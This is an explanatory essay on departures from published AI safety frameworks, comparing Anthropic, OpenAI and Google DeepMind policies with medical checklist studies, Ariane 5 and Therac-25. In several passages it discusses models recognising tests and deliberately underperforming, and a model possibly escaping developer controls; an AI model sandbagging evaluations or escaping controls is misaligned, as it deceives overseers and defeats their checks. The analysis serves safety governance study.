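# Skipping parts of published AI safety protocols: when it is justified and how it has gone

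## What AI safety protocols require and what counts as skipping a part

An AI safety protocol is a written set of steps that people who build or use an AI system follow to keep it from causing serious harm. The most prominent protocols are frontier safety frameworks, in which a developer publishes how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do about the results. These risks include help with biological weapons, large-scale computer attacks, and AI systems that work against the people running them. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released its framework in September 2023, and other developers followed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All twelve companies specified who is accountable and how the policy can change. Nine said how often they would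 test, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

Developers and projects that build on their models sometimes skip steps in a safety protocol. A team may think a test is irrelevant to its product, too slow, or pointless while rivals run none. Whether skipping it is defensible depends first on what the protocol required, which can take some close reading to establish.

### How three frameworks work

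In each framework, the developer names a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability, and states which safeguards it will put in place if a model reaches that level. Safeguards are measures that make harm less likely, such as access limits, monitoring or security for the model's files.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The other three cover novel weapons of that kind, sabotage by AI systems that an organisation relies on heavily, and models that automate or dramatically speed up research. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report describing the dangers of its models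 and explaining whether it thinks the benefits justify them. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the danger anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must also approve it.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), from April 2025, tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The company's practice has changed since then. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new text was coming. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November, describes three stages: research in sealed computing environments, practical use by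 employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. OpenAI's current requirements are therefore spread across the older framework and the newer posts.

Google DeepMind, the laboratory that develops Google's Gemini models, calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework*, staff identify risks and assess them as they would be without safeguards before turning to mitigation. In April 2026 the company added lower "tracked" levels. According to the newsletter post *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these trigger proportionate assessment and mitigation when a risk has become significant but the model is still below the critical level. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, a governance body inside the company must also approve a safety case before any broad release.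 A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

OpenAI has introduced safety cases as well, and Anthropic now asks for "strong arguments" where it once listed controls. This changes what counts as skipping a step. Anyone with access can spot a missing control on a list of twelve, but when a protocol requires a convincing argument, a team can leave out a test and still claim to comply, as long as the remaining evidence satisfies whoever approves the argument. Anthropic reasonably explains that fixed lists proved too rigid for future models. It also concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

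### One model's path to release

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. Its route to the public shows the usual order of steps.

Safety protocols begin with testing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers elicitation, which means getting the best performance a model can give, because a weak test makes a model look safer than it is. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the testers identified who might do harm and how, then assessed Argon against both the critical and the tracked levels. They also examined whether the model recognised that it was being tested and deliberately underperformed. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on the report, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Argon's awareness of being tested was much higher than before, with unclear effects on the results.

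Next, the developer compares the results with its thresholds, and often the answer is unclear. Google could not rule out that Argon had reached several of them, as Mowshowitz points out. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in a model called Astra. By 1 September it had gathered more evidence and judged, in *Path to Astra*, that the model did meet the Critical threshold, meaning that with suitable tools and access, Astra could discover new security holes in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack through them without step-by-step human direction. A protocol that called for safeguards only after a confirmed crossing would have required nothing new in the 25 days between the two statements. OpenAI did not wait for confirmation, and in *Pacing model development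 in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) it described work on stronger monitoring and containment throughout training.

For Argon, Google's safeguards include interventions while the model is answering, monitoring of the model's behaviour, and a programme called Fairwind that gives trusted users special access. Google and independent testers reviewed the model, and Google took part in the US government's voluntary scheme for access before release. The Indian Express, in *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model*, reported that Google would release the model in stages, first to trusted cyber defenders, then to paying developers and subscribers, and then to everyone else. A developer can also decide against release, as OpenAI did with Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, or delay training. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic delayed the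 start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to meet safety standards it had just raised.

The last steps are publication and monitoring. Google published the 217-page safety report and a 14-page model card, which describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards and which other developers call a system card. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), the company's post introducing its safety work, appeared on 13 October, nearly two weeks after the announcement. Whether a gap like that would count as a departure depends on the protocol's wording, such as whether it ties publication to first outside access or to general release. After launch, Google monitors use and acts against accounts that break its rules.

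### Requirements and recommendations

Skipping a step breaks a commitment only if the protocol requires that step, though skipping a recommended step may still be unwise. The verbs help distinguish requirements from recommendations. Anthropic's statement that it "will publish" a Risk Report every three to six months is a requirement. Its statement that it "will aim to minimize redactions" requires an effort, and an outsider would have trouble proving that Anthropic had not made one. "May" usually leaves a choice. If Anthropic confirms an internal report of noncompliance that involves a material safety risk, it will notify its board and "may" notify the public.

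The verbs can mislead, though, because "may" can set a requirement and "will" can express only a goal. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company "may deploy or store a model" if the model is far enough from the thresholds, or if stronger safeguards are in place and a further assessment is complete. A release that met neither condition would have broken the rule. By contrast, one goal in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, began "We will establish". The goal, preserved in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), was an in-house method for finding jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders whom Anthropic rewards for finding them. Anthropic held the goal with "moderate confidence", and the policy describes Roadmap goals as "not hard commitments".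 The company finished this one early, but missing it would not have violated the protocol.

A firm verb also achieves little when the duty it describes is vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, argues that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This seems right as a point about wording, because even a weak safeguard satisfies a text that doesn't state how well safeguards must work.

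Conditional requirements can also be hard to interpret. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must obtain outside review of a Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic declared in a stock-market filing that it had met this threshold, based on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress. The day before, in the system card for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had stated with some uncertainty that this model had not met the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the threshold also covers an expected doubling in the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic now issued a heavily redacted report on Mythos 5.2, the text would support two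 readings. Read strictly, it requires review only for models that cross the threshold, which Mythos 5.2 has not, but the rule's purpose suggests that review should be required once the company considers the threshold met.

These requirements apply to the developer that wrote the protocol. A hospital that builds a tool on Claude has not promised to produce a Risk Report, and its duties come from Anthropic's conditions of use. *AI has feelings?* (Hindustan Times) describes changes to Anthropic's usage policy that require a person with authority to review and change Claude's recommendations in high-risk uses in health, law and finance. If the hospital drops that reviewer, it departs from the usage policy, but this does not affect Anthropic's compliance with its own framework. Whether a protocol has legal force is a separate question. Anthropic (2026) calls its framework voluntary, and OpenAI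 (2026) keeps a separate document on its legal duties.

### Six kinds of departure

A departure is any case in which a project does not do what the protocol says, with or without permission. Tailoring means adapting the protocol to a project before the work starts, with reasons for each change. A waiver is recorded permission not to meet a requirement that applies. A revision changes the protocol's published text. In a disputed reading, the project maintains that it has complied, but others read the same text and disagree. An unnoticed error occurs when a team fails to carry out a step properly but believes it has succeeded. In a knowing violation, the team omits a step without permission, knowing that the step is required.

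Suppose a protocol contains this rule: "Before release, the developer will test the model for its ability to help make biological weapons."

| Kind | What happens to the test | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Tailoring | Before work starts, the team replaces it with a shorter test suited to a narrow model and records why | The record, if the developer publishes it |
| Waiver | The test applies, but an authorised officer signs permission to release without it | The signed permission, if the developer publishes it |
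| Revision | The developer deletes the rule, then releases the model | The old and new texts, if both stay public |
| Disputed reading | The team tests an early version and argues that this counts as testing "the model" | The wording, and the facts if the developer discloses them |
| Unnoticed error | A faulty setup cuts off the model's answers, and the team records a low score as genuine | Usually nothing until someone finds the fault |
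| Knowing violation | The team releases the model untested, knowing that the rule applies | Usually nothing without an auditor, an insider or a confession |

A real case can fit more than one row. In October 2024, on the web page where it logs changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) listed its own shortfalls from the first year. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month interval ended. The definition of the interval was ambiguous, the testers had used the extra days to improve their methods, and Anthropic then extended the interval to six months. The same tests therefore involved a missed deadline, an arguable reading of the policy and a revision to it. Anthropic had also replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy specified for testing autonomy, although one could read the policy as requiring a change to its text first. Some tests also lacked basic elicitation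 techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. This looks most like an error, but Anthropic did not say whether the testers knew of the gap at the time. Anthropic, assessing its own lapses, judged the risk minimal in every instance.

The kind of departure determines who can check it. Revisions are the easiest to follow. Anthropic keeps past versions of its policy online with a log of changes, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the changes since the previous report. For example, readers can see that in May 2025 the company excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security standard had to stop. Before that, it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Readers can also dispute the reasons Anthropic gave for the change.

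Outsiders can inspect tailoring and waivers only to the extent that the developer publishes its records. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy contains no waiver procedure. The closest provision is a promise to either keep to the safeguards described in a Risk Report or report noteworthy deviations, generally in a later report, so the public may learn of a deviation months after it happens. When a reading of the policy is disputed, outsiders can compare the text with what the company did, but Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the "judgment calls" on what the policy means.

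People inside the company are usually the ones who reveal errors and knowing violations. Anthropic lets staff report suspected noncompliance anonymously and shows the unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees. Roughly once a year, it commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. The reviewers assess procedure rather than substantive outcomes, so they are more likely to notice a missing report than a badly run test. Public evidence about departures therefore consists disproportionately of revisions and of lapses that developers chose to disclose, and a short list of known violations is weak evidence that violations are rare.

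## What is lost when one step is left out

How much is lost by leaving out a step depends on what the step was for and which other steps relied on it, so two teams that each skip one item on a list of twelve may run very different risks.

### What each step is for

Most steps in a safety protocol serve one of five purposes. Some look for hazards, as when Google's testers examined whether Gemini 4 Argon could help someone build a chemical weapon. Safeguards reduce the danger. Reviews by a second team or by outsiders check someone else's work. Monitoring after release lets the developer notice failures that the earlier steps missed. System cards and risk reports inform outsiders, who can then object or take their own precautions.

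A team that skips a test may never learn that its model needs a safeguard, whereas a team that skips the safeguard at least knows about the danger. Most reviews confirm the original work, so skipping one usually has no visible effect and matters only when that work was wrong. Without monitoring, a failure can continue for longer before anyone stops it. Withholding a report may lead a hospital that builds on the model to omit a precaution it would otherwise have taken, even though the model itself is unchanged.

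A step can also look redundant even though another step depends on it. For example, a hurried team might skip checking whether a model recognises a test and deliberately underperforms, because this check doesn't directly measure weapons capabilities. But a low score on the weapons tests is only reassuring if the model was trying. A falsely low score can also leave the model without safeguards that the framework would otherwise require. Similarly, a team might stop keeping detailed logs because its monitoring software already flags abuse, leaving its investigators with nothing to examine when the software raises an alarm. Before dropping a step, a team should find out who uses its results.

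### Residual risk with several checks

Residual risk is the chance of harm that remains after the steps that were carried out. A simple way to estimate it is to multiply the chance that a flaw is present by the chance that every check misses it.

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of having a dangerous flaw. Two internal checks, A and B, miss such a flaw 20% and 30% of the time, and an external check, C, misses it 10% of the time. If the three checks worked independently, they would all miss the flaw with probability 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.006. The probability that the model has the flaw and passes all three checks would then be 0.02 × 0.006 = 0.00012.

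This estimate is too low if A and B can go wrong together. Perhaps both internal teams assume that users will reach the model only through the company's own app, while the flaw affects customers who connect to the model directly. Engineers call this a common-cause failure: several checks fail at once because they share an assumption, a tool or a team. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a shared assumption blinds both internal checks. The formula becomes:

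Residual risk = p × [s + (1 − s) × a × b] × c

The chance that the flaw is present is p, the chance that the shared assumption makes checks A and B both miss it is s, and the miss rate of C is c. When the shared assumption causes no trouble, A and B have miss rates a and b. The chance that both internal checks miss the flaw is therefore s + (1 − s)ab = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.107. Multiplying by p = 0.02 and c = 0.1 gives about 0.00021, or roughly 1 in 4,700, which is nearly double the risk without the shared assumption.

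| Checks carried out | Chance that all of them miss the flaw | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.0107 | 0.00021 |
| A and C, without B | 0.024 | 0.00048 |
| A and B, without C | 0.107 | 0.0021 |
| A, B and C, but C shares the assumption too | 0.0557 | 0.0011 |

Leaving out B slightly more than doubles the risk, while leaving out C multiplies it by ten, partly because C is the most accurate of the three checks. The last row isolates the effect of independence. C still misses only 10% of flaws in ordinary circumstances, but it now has the same blind spot as A and B, and the risk is five times as high as in the first row. An independent reviewer who missed half of all flaws would reduce the risk slightly more than C does in this row.

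In this example, adding more internal checks can't make up for the loss of C, which is independent of them. Even with an unlimited number of internal checks, the 5% chance of a shared blind spot would remain, so the residual risk would be at least 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, about twice the risk with only A and C.

The figures are illustrative. The 5% would be the hardest to estimate, since a team that could name its mistaken assumption would normally correct it. The formula also treats every missed flaw as harmful and every detected flaw as fixed. A team weighing an exception can still compare the alternatives by using its own estimates in the formula, but it should try a range of values for s.

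Removing one check may also change how well the others work. Suppose the external reviewers mostly read B's report instead of testing the model themselves. Without that report, they might miss 40% of flaws instead of 10%. Leaving out B would raise the residual risk to about 0.0019, nearly as high as leaving out C altogether. Working for another organisation does not by itself make a reviewer independent. If outside testers use the developer's questions and elicitation methods, a weakness in those methods will affect both sets of results. A model that recognises tests and underperforms on them could also mislead both the developer and the outside testers.

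### Partial compliance in medicine

Hospitals have better data than AI developers on what happens when people follow only part of a protocol, because they repeat the same short procedures thousands of times and count the deaths and infections afterward.

In 2008 the World Health Organization introduced a 19-item checklist for surgery, which teams go through in three stages, the last before the surgeons leave the operating room. In a 2012 study, Van Klei, Hoff and colleagues examined its effects at a Dutch university hospital, using the records of 25,513 adults who had surgery before or after its introduction. Deaths in hospital within 30 days fell from 3.13% to 2.85%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, other illnesses and type of surgery, the odds of death were 15% lower after the checklist was introduced (odds ratio 0.85, 95%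 confidence interval 0.73 to 0.98).

The results differed sharply according to how much of the checklist the team had completed:

| Checklist | Odds ratio for death | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fully completed | 0.44 | 0.28 to 0.70 |
| Partly completed | 1.09 | 0.78 to 1.52 |
| Not completed | 1.16 | 0.86 to 1.56 |

Since operations without a completed checklist have their own odds ratio, the comparison is presumably with patients treated before the checklist was introduced. The researchers used past records, and teams were not randomly assigned to complete the checklist or abandon it, so the figures suggest but cannot establish that a partly completed checklist is worthless. A team may leave boxes blank because the operation is urgent or the patient is deteriorating. Easier cases would then collect in the "fully completed" group and harder ones in the other two, which could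 produce this pattern even if the checklist were useless. Adjusting for illnesses in the hospital's records only partly solves this problem, because those records may not show how badly an operation was going.

Staffing and time of day may also matter. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates*, a study of gynaecological surgery, found the form in the patient's chart in 93% of cases, but less often after night shifts than after day shifts. Only 22% of the forms had every item ticked, so a hospital could report very good or very poor compliance for the same operations, depending on which figure it chose.

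Differences between hospitals can mislead in the same way. *The surgical safety checklist and patient outcomes after surgery* (2018) covered 44,814 patients in 497 hospitals across 27 countries. Patients whose teams used the checklist had about half the odds of dying, but their complication rate was no lower. This is odd if the checklist saves lives mainly by preventing complications such as infections. The researchers acknowledged that the lower mortality might reflect better care in hospitals where checklists were routine.

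A randomised trial gives stronger evidence that the checklist itself can help. In *Causal Analysis of World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality* (2019), Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues analysed 3,702 operations at one hospital from a Norwegian trial that introduced the checklist to groups of staff in stages, in random order. When staff used all three parts of the checklist, surgical infections fell from 7.4% to 3.6%. The share of patients who received antibiotics before the first incision rose from 54.5% to 63.1%, which suggests one way the checklist could have prevented infections. The trial randomised when staff received the checklist, but staff decided how thoroughly to use it, so the evidence for having a checklist is stronger than the evidence against completing only part of it.

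The wider literature is mixed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* (De Jager, McKenna and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 25 studies, only four of which had a control group observed over the same period. Complications fell significantly in 10 of the 20 studies that measured them, and deaths in 4 of 18. The reviewers found no significant fall in deaths in any developed country, which fits van Klei's unadjusted figures but not the adjusted ones. They also warned that ticking boxes could give staff a false sense of security.

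The largest single-country study in that review, by Urbach and colleagues, covered 101 hospitals in Canada. After these hospitals introduced checklists, mortality fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. According to *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, a summary on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, the physician Lucian Leape responded that hospitals need to adapt the checklist to local conditions, train staff and involve the whole team. The surgeon Atul Gawande, who had co-authored an earlier study that found benefits, questioned the Canadian study's methods. Leape's explanation is plausible but hard to test with existing research, because only 38% of the 300 studies in *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022) described, even partly,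 how teams completed the list.

To prevent bloodstream infections from central lines, which are tubes that doctors place in a large vein, hospitals combine five measures in a "bundle": clean hands, full sterile barriers, the antiseptic chlorhexidine, careful choice of the insertion site, and a daily check on whether the patient still needs the line. Furuya, Dick and colleagues (2011), in *Central Line Bundle Implementation in US Intensive Care Units*, surveyed infection-control managers at 250 US hospitals, 57% of those eligible. Of the 415 intensive care units in the survey, 204 had a written bundle policy, and 91 of these monitored compliance. Only 35 reported following the bundle at least 95% of the time.

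Units that carried out at least one of three measures (barriers, site choice or the daily check) at least 95% of the time had lower infection rates. Neither having a policy nor monitoring compliance that turned out to be middling was associated with fewer infections. Furuya and colleagues estimated that moving from none of the three measures to at least one would reduce a unit's infections by 38%, from about 2.7 to 1.7 per 1,000 days of line use. They found no clear additional benefit from following the whole bundle, but so few units were fully compliant that the analysis could have missed a large one.

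The 38% figure also depends on leaving chlorhexidine out of the analysis, since including it weakened the association. This is surprising because clinical trials have shown that chlorhexidine works. The researchers suggested that staff might not be letting it dry before inserting the line. If so, these units were recording the step as done but losing part of its benefit.

Because the managers reported their own compliance, the researchers checked whether hospitals were exaggerating. A hospital that exaggerated its compliance would presumably also underreport pneumonia among patients on ventilators, which the bundle does not target. But pneumonia rates were no lower in units with high bundle compliance. This is some evidence that hospitals weren't exaggerating, and that compliant units didn't simply give better care of every kind. It doesn't rule out every other difference between the units,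 such as how ill their patients were.

A larger follow-up, *Central Line–Associated Bloodstream Infection Reduction and Bundle Compliance in Intensive Care Units* (Furuya, Dick and colleagues, 2016), surveyed 984 units in 632 hospitals. Excellent compliance with just one measure was associated with a 23% lower infection rate, and excellent compliance with all five with a 33% lower rate. The confidence intervals overlap, so the benefit of the other four measures is uncertain. This study was also observational, and hospitals with better-resourced infection-prevention departments had lower rates too.

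The surgical figures suggest that partial compliance achieves nothing, while the bundle figures suggest that one measure done well achieves much of the benefit. Confounding may explain some of this difference, and so may the fact that the bundle's measures can work separately. A clean barrier still helps if nobody chose the best vein, whereas a surgical checklist depends more on people passing information to one another. AI protocols contain steps of both kinds, so neither percentage transfers to them. The bundle studies do give reason to doubt that publishing a protocol, or carrying out its steps carelessly, reduces risk.

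### When added layers cause accidents

The residual-risk formula assumes that adding a check never increases risk. Charles Perrow, a Yale sociologist, challenged that assumption in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning a fault in one part quickly affects others. In such systems, several small failures eventually combine in a way nobody foresaw. Safety devices add parts and connections, which creates more ways for failures to combine.

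Extra layers can also change how people behave. Workers may leave a problem for the next check to catch, while managers may run the system faster and maintenance crews may delay repairs because they trust the backup. Too much written guidance can be a hazard as well. In 1996, a cargo fire brought down ValuJet Flight 592 and killed all 110 people on board. The airline's maintenance manual contained the correct procedures, but it was so long that it gave staff little practical help.

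An added layer could lose its value if it made other reviewers less careful. In the earlier example, a third internal check that misses 30% of flaws and shares the blind spot of A and B would lower the residual risk from 0.00021 to about 0.00013. If the external reviewers relaxed because of it and began to miss 16% of flaws instead of 10%, the risk would return to about 0.00021.

Perrow's objection applies more strongly to automated safeguards than to written reviews. Software that automatically blocks a model's actions or shuts down its servers becomes part of the running system and can fail in combination with it. A written review before release leaves people time to think, so its main danger is false confidence. A system can also become safer overall as it grows more complex. Airliners' automated systems became much more complex after the 1980s, and by the mid-2010s the accident record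 had improved about fivefold, although the automation did cause new kinds of confusion in the cockpit.

Perrow's argument is a good reason to simplify a protocol deliberately, by removing a layer and then checking how the remaining ones work together. It is a weaker defence for a team that drops a step shortly before release, when colleagues may still be relying on that step.

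## Skipping a step because it does not seem to apply

A team that skips a step as inapplicable is claiming either that the hazard behind the step cannot arise in its project or that the rule, as worded, does not cover the project. Such claims are often true, and a protocol that did not allow for them would waste effort on tests whose results could not matter.

### Why written procedures fit real work imperfectly

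People write protocols before they do the work, so they have to guess what future projects will look like. Some protocols therefore include conditions for when a step is required. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI assesses a deployment only if it could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report addresses. Compressed or fine-tuned (further trained) versions of a model below the High threshold ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless OpenAI has reason to think their abilities have grown significantly. Testers also match their methods to the access outsiders will have. If OpenAI plans to release a model's files, testers should try fine-tuning it, because an attacker could do the same. That work may be unnecessary for a model that stays on OpenAI's servers.

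Sidney Dekker, a researcher on human error, argues in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (2003) that a procedure is a resource people have to interpret, because no text can specify every situation. Safety then depends on their skill in judging when and how to adapt it. He contrasts this with the view that a procedure is the safest known way to do a job, and that safety comes from making people follow it. He admits that investigators may blame workers for rigidity if they stick to a rule that doesn't fit, and for breaking the rule if they adapt it and fail.

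One of Dekker's examples is Swissair Flight 111, whose crew smelled smoke after leaving New York in September 1998. The co-pilot suggested descending quickly and dumping fuel early, while the captain wanted to work through the smoke checklists. The aircraft crashed off Nova Scotia, killing all 229 people on board. Canadian investigators later calculated that even an immediate emergency descent would probably not have got the aircraft onto a runway in time, so the example is weaker than it looks. It still shows why adapting is hard, because the crew had to judge whether the checklists suited their fire before they knew how fast it was spreading.

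Andrew Hale and David Borys found the same two views when they reviewed research on workplace safety rules for their two-part paper *Working to rule, or working safely?* (2013). Their proposal draws on both. They say organisations still need explicit rules, but should monitor how people use them, involve those people in writing them, and keep them up to date through regular discussion with supervisors and with technical, safety and legal experts. This supports having a good way to change rules much more than it supports a team exempting itself without telling anyone.

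The research also deals largely with skilled people doing familiar work, such as pilots and mechanics, who often see quickly whether an adaptation has worked. By contrast, an AI developer deciding whether to run a test is dealing with a new model, usually has days or weeks to think, and benefits commercially if it decides the test does not apply. Much of the harm from a wrong decision would fall on other people. The poor fit between rules and work therefore suggests that some exceptions will be justified, but gives little reason to trust any particular one.

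### Naming the assumption

A team can test its claim that a step does not apply by writing down which harm the step guards against and which fact makes that harm impossible in this project. The claim assumes that fact, so the team then looks for evidence from the present project about whether the assumption is true.

Suppose a team wants to skip the fine-tuning test because outsiders will not be able to retrain its model. Even if the model's files are private, customers may be able to fine-tune it through an online service, as many companies allow. The team needs to ask whoever runs that service what customers will be able to do at launch and later. OpenAI's framework cites enabling fine-tuning as an example of a change that can make earlier reports on a model inapplicable. An exemption based on restricted access should therefore end when the restriction is lifted.

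Skipping a test because the hazard is absent is also different from skipping it because the team expects the model to be found safe. A model that only converts speech to text cannot answer questions about growing pathogens, so a test made of such questions does not apply to it. But a chatbot that scored low on last year's weapons test could score high on this year's, and a team that skips the test is relying on the kind of prediction the test is meant to check.

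Sometimes the only way to check an assumption is to carry out the step. The team then has no grounds for calling the step inapplicable, though it may have other reasons to skip it. In other cases, a short calculation would settle the question, as it would have for the first Ariane 5 rocket.

### Ariane 5: a limit that held for the previous rocket

The first Ariane 5 rocket swerved off course, broke up and exploded on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the report of an inquiry board chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the loss to software reused from Ariane 4.

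The software ran in the inertial reference system, which tracks a rocket's orientation and movement. One function aligned the system before launch. On Ariane 4, this function kept running briefly after lift-off so that controllers could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 did not need this, but the engineers kept the function. The board presumed that they had not wanted to change software that worked well.

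About 37 seconds into the sequence, the function tried to convert a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The value was too large, and the unit shut down. The backup unit ran identical software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated diagnostic output from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. This was a common-cause failure. The second unit protected the rocket against a broken part, but not against a mistake in the software both units ran.

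The engineers had foreseen this type of error. They identified seven variables that could cause it and protected four. Protecting all seven would have exceeded their target of using at most 80% of the computer's capacity. They left the other three unprotected, including the horizontal one, because they reasoned that these values were either physically limited or far below the maximum.

For Ariane 4 this was correct. But Ariane 5 followed a different path and built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the three unprotected variables. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the system's specification. The assumption that the value would stay within the limit on Ariane 5's path was easy to state, and engineers could have tested it on paper by comparing the predicted value with the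 limit.

The partners also skipped the test that would have exposed the mistake. The supplier could have put the unit on a turntable and fed it simulated signals for an Ariane 5 flight, but nobody did. Later simulations of the whole rocket used a computer model of the unit's output instead of the real unit, because the engineers regarded the unit as already qualified, the simulation facility could not produce precise enough test signals, and connecting the real hardware would have been complicated. These difficulties limited how well a full simulation could test navigation accuracy, but a much less precise test would have caught a value that was too large to store.

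The evidence that the omitted step would have caught the fault is unusually strong. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software with the actual flight path and reproduced the failure. The board concluded that a ground test by the supplier or at acceptance would have revealed the problem. The test would have had to use the new trajectory and cover the first 40 seconds of flight, because the software would have passed a repeat of the Ariane 4 tests.

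### Therac-25: software without its old protection

The Therac-25 was a radiation-therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the events in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

AECL's previous machine, the Therac-20, had independent circuits that monitored the electron beam and mechanical interlocks that stopped treatment if parts were in the wrong position. For the Therac-25, AECL decided not to duplicate all of this hardware and relied more on software, some of it adapted from earlier machines. A second check in hardware seemed unnecessary if software could check the beam and the position of the parts. This assumed that the software was reliable by itself, but AECL could not infer that from the earlier machines,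 because they had hardware to stop the beam when the software went wrong.

Two fatal overdoses at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, in March and April 1986 revealed one of the faults. The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target. The operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly changed the entry to electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction completed in that time. The machine then fired the stronger beam without the target in place.

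The Therac-20 had the same software fault. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that fuses blew and circuit breakers tripped on his machine when new students typed unusual sequences of commands. The hardware was stopping the beam, so the fault led to repairs instead of overdoses. This is close to a natural experiment, since both machines had the same fault but only one lacked the hardware protection. It is good evidence that the omitted safeguards would have prevented the injuries in Tyler, even if nobody had found the fault.

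AECL also left software errors out of its hazard analysis. In March 1983 it drew up a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it. The analysts assumed that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and they excluded any that remained. They attributed computer errors to broken components or random interference. They put the chance that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion, a figure for which Leveson and Turner found no justification.

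A fuller analysis might not have caught the fault. The Tyler hospital's physicist and the operator reproduced it only after practising until they could type the correction fast enough. An analyst could have added "software selects the wrong beam" to the diagram without discovering how this might happen. But the analyst would still have seen that a single software error could give a patient an overdose, which would have been a strong reason to keep the interlocks.

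Keeping the interlocks would also have helped against faults that nobody had imagined. A different programming error caused the overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The software used a counter that returned to zero on every 256th pass, and whenever it did, the program skipped a check on the position of the machine's parts. A mechanical interlock would probably have stopped the beam here too, because it responds to where the parts are, regardless of what the computer has calculated.

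### OpenAI and the misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

In recent disputes over AI safety frameworks, by contrast, nobody has traced an accident to a skipped step. The evidence concerns whether that step applied and what the company knew when it decided. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks whether AI companies keep to their policies, raised several of these disputes. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives the group's account of three.

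In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it treated as having High cybersecurity capability. A table in the company's framework lists the requirements for each capability level. At High cyber capability, large-scale internal deployment requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", where misalignment means that a model causes harm by itself, without a malicious user. The requirements column contains no further condition. The column beside it, which describes the risk, includes the possibility that a model might escape OpenAI's controls if it combined cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

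OpenAI explained in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model had both abilities. It called its wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it. The Midas Project maintains that High cyber capability alone triggered the requirement, and that OpenAI therefore broke the California law that requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, also quotes Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who saw no ambiguity in the documents.

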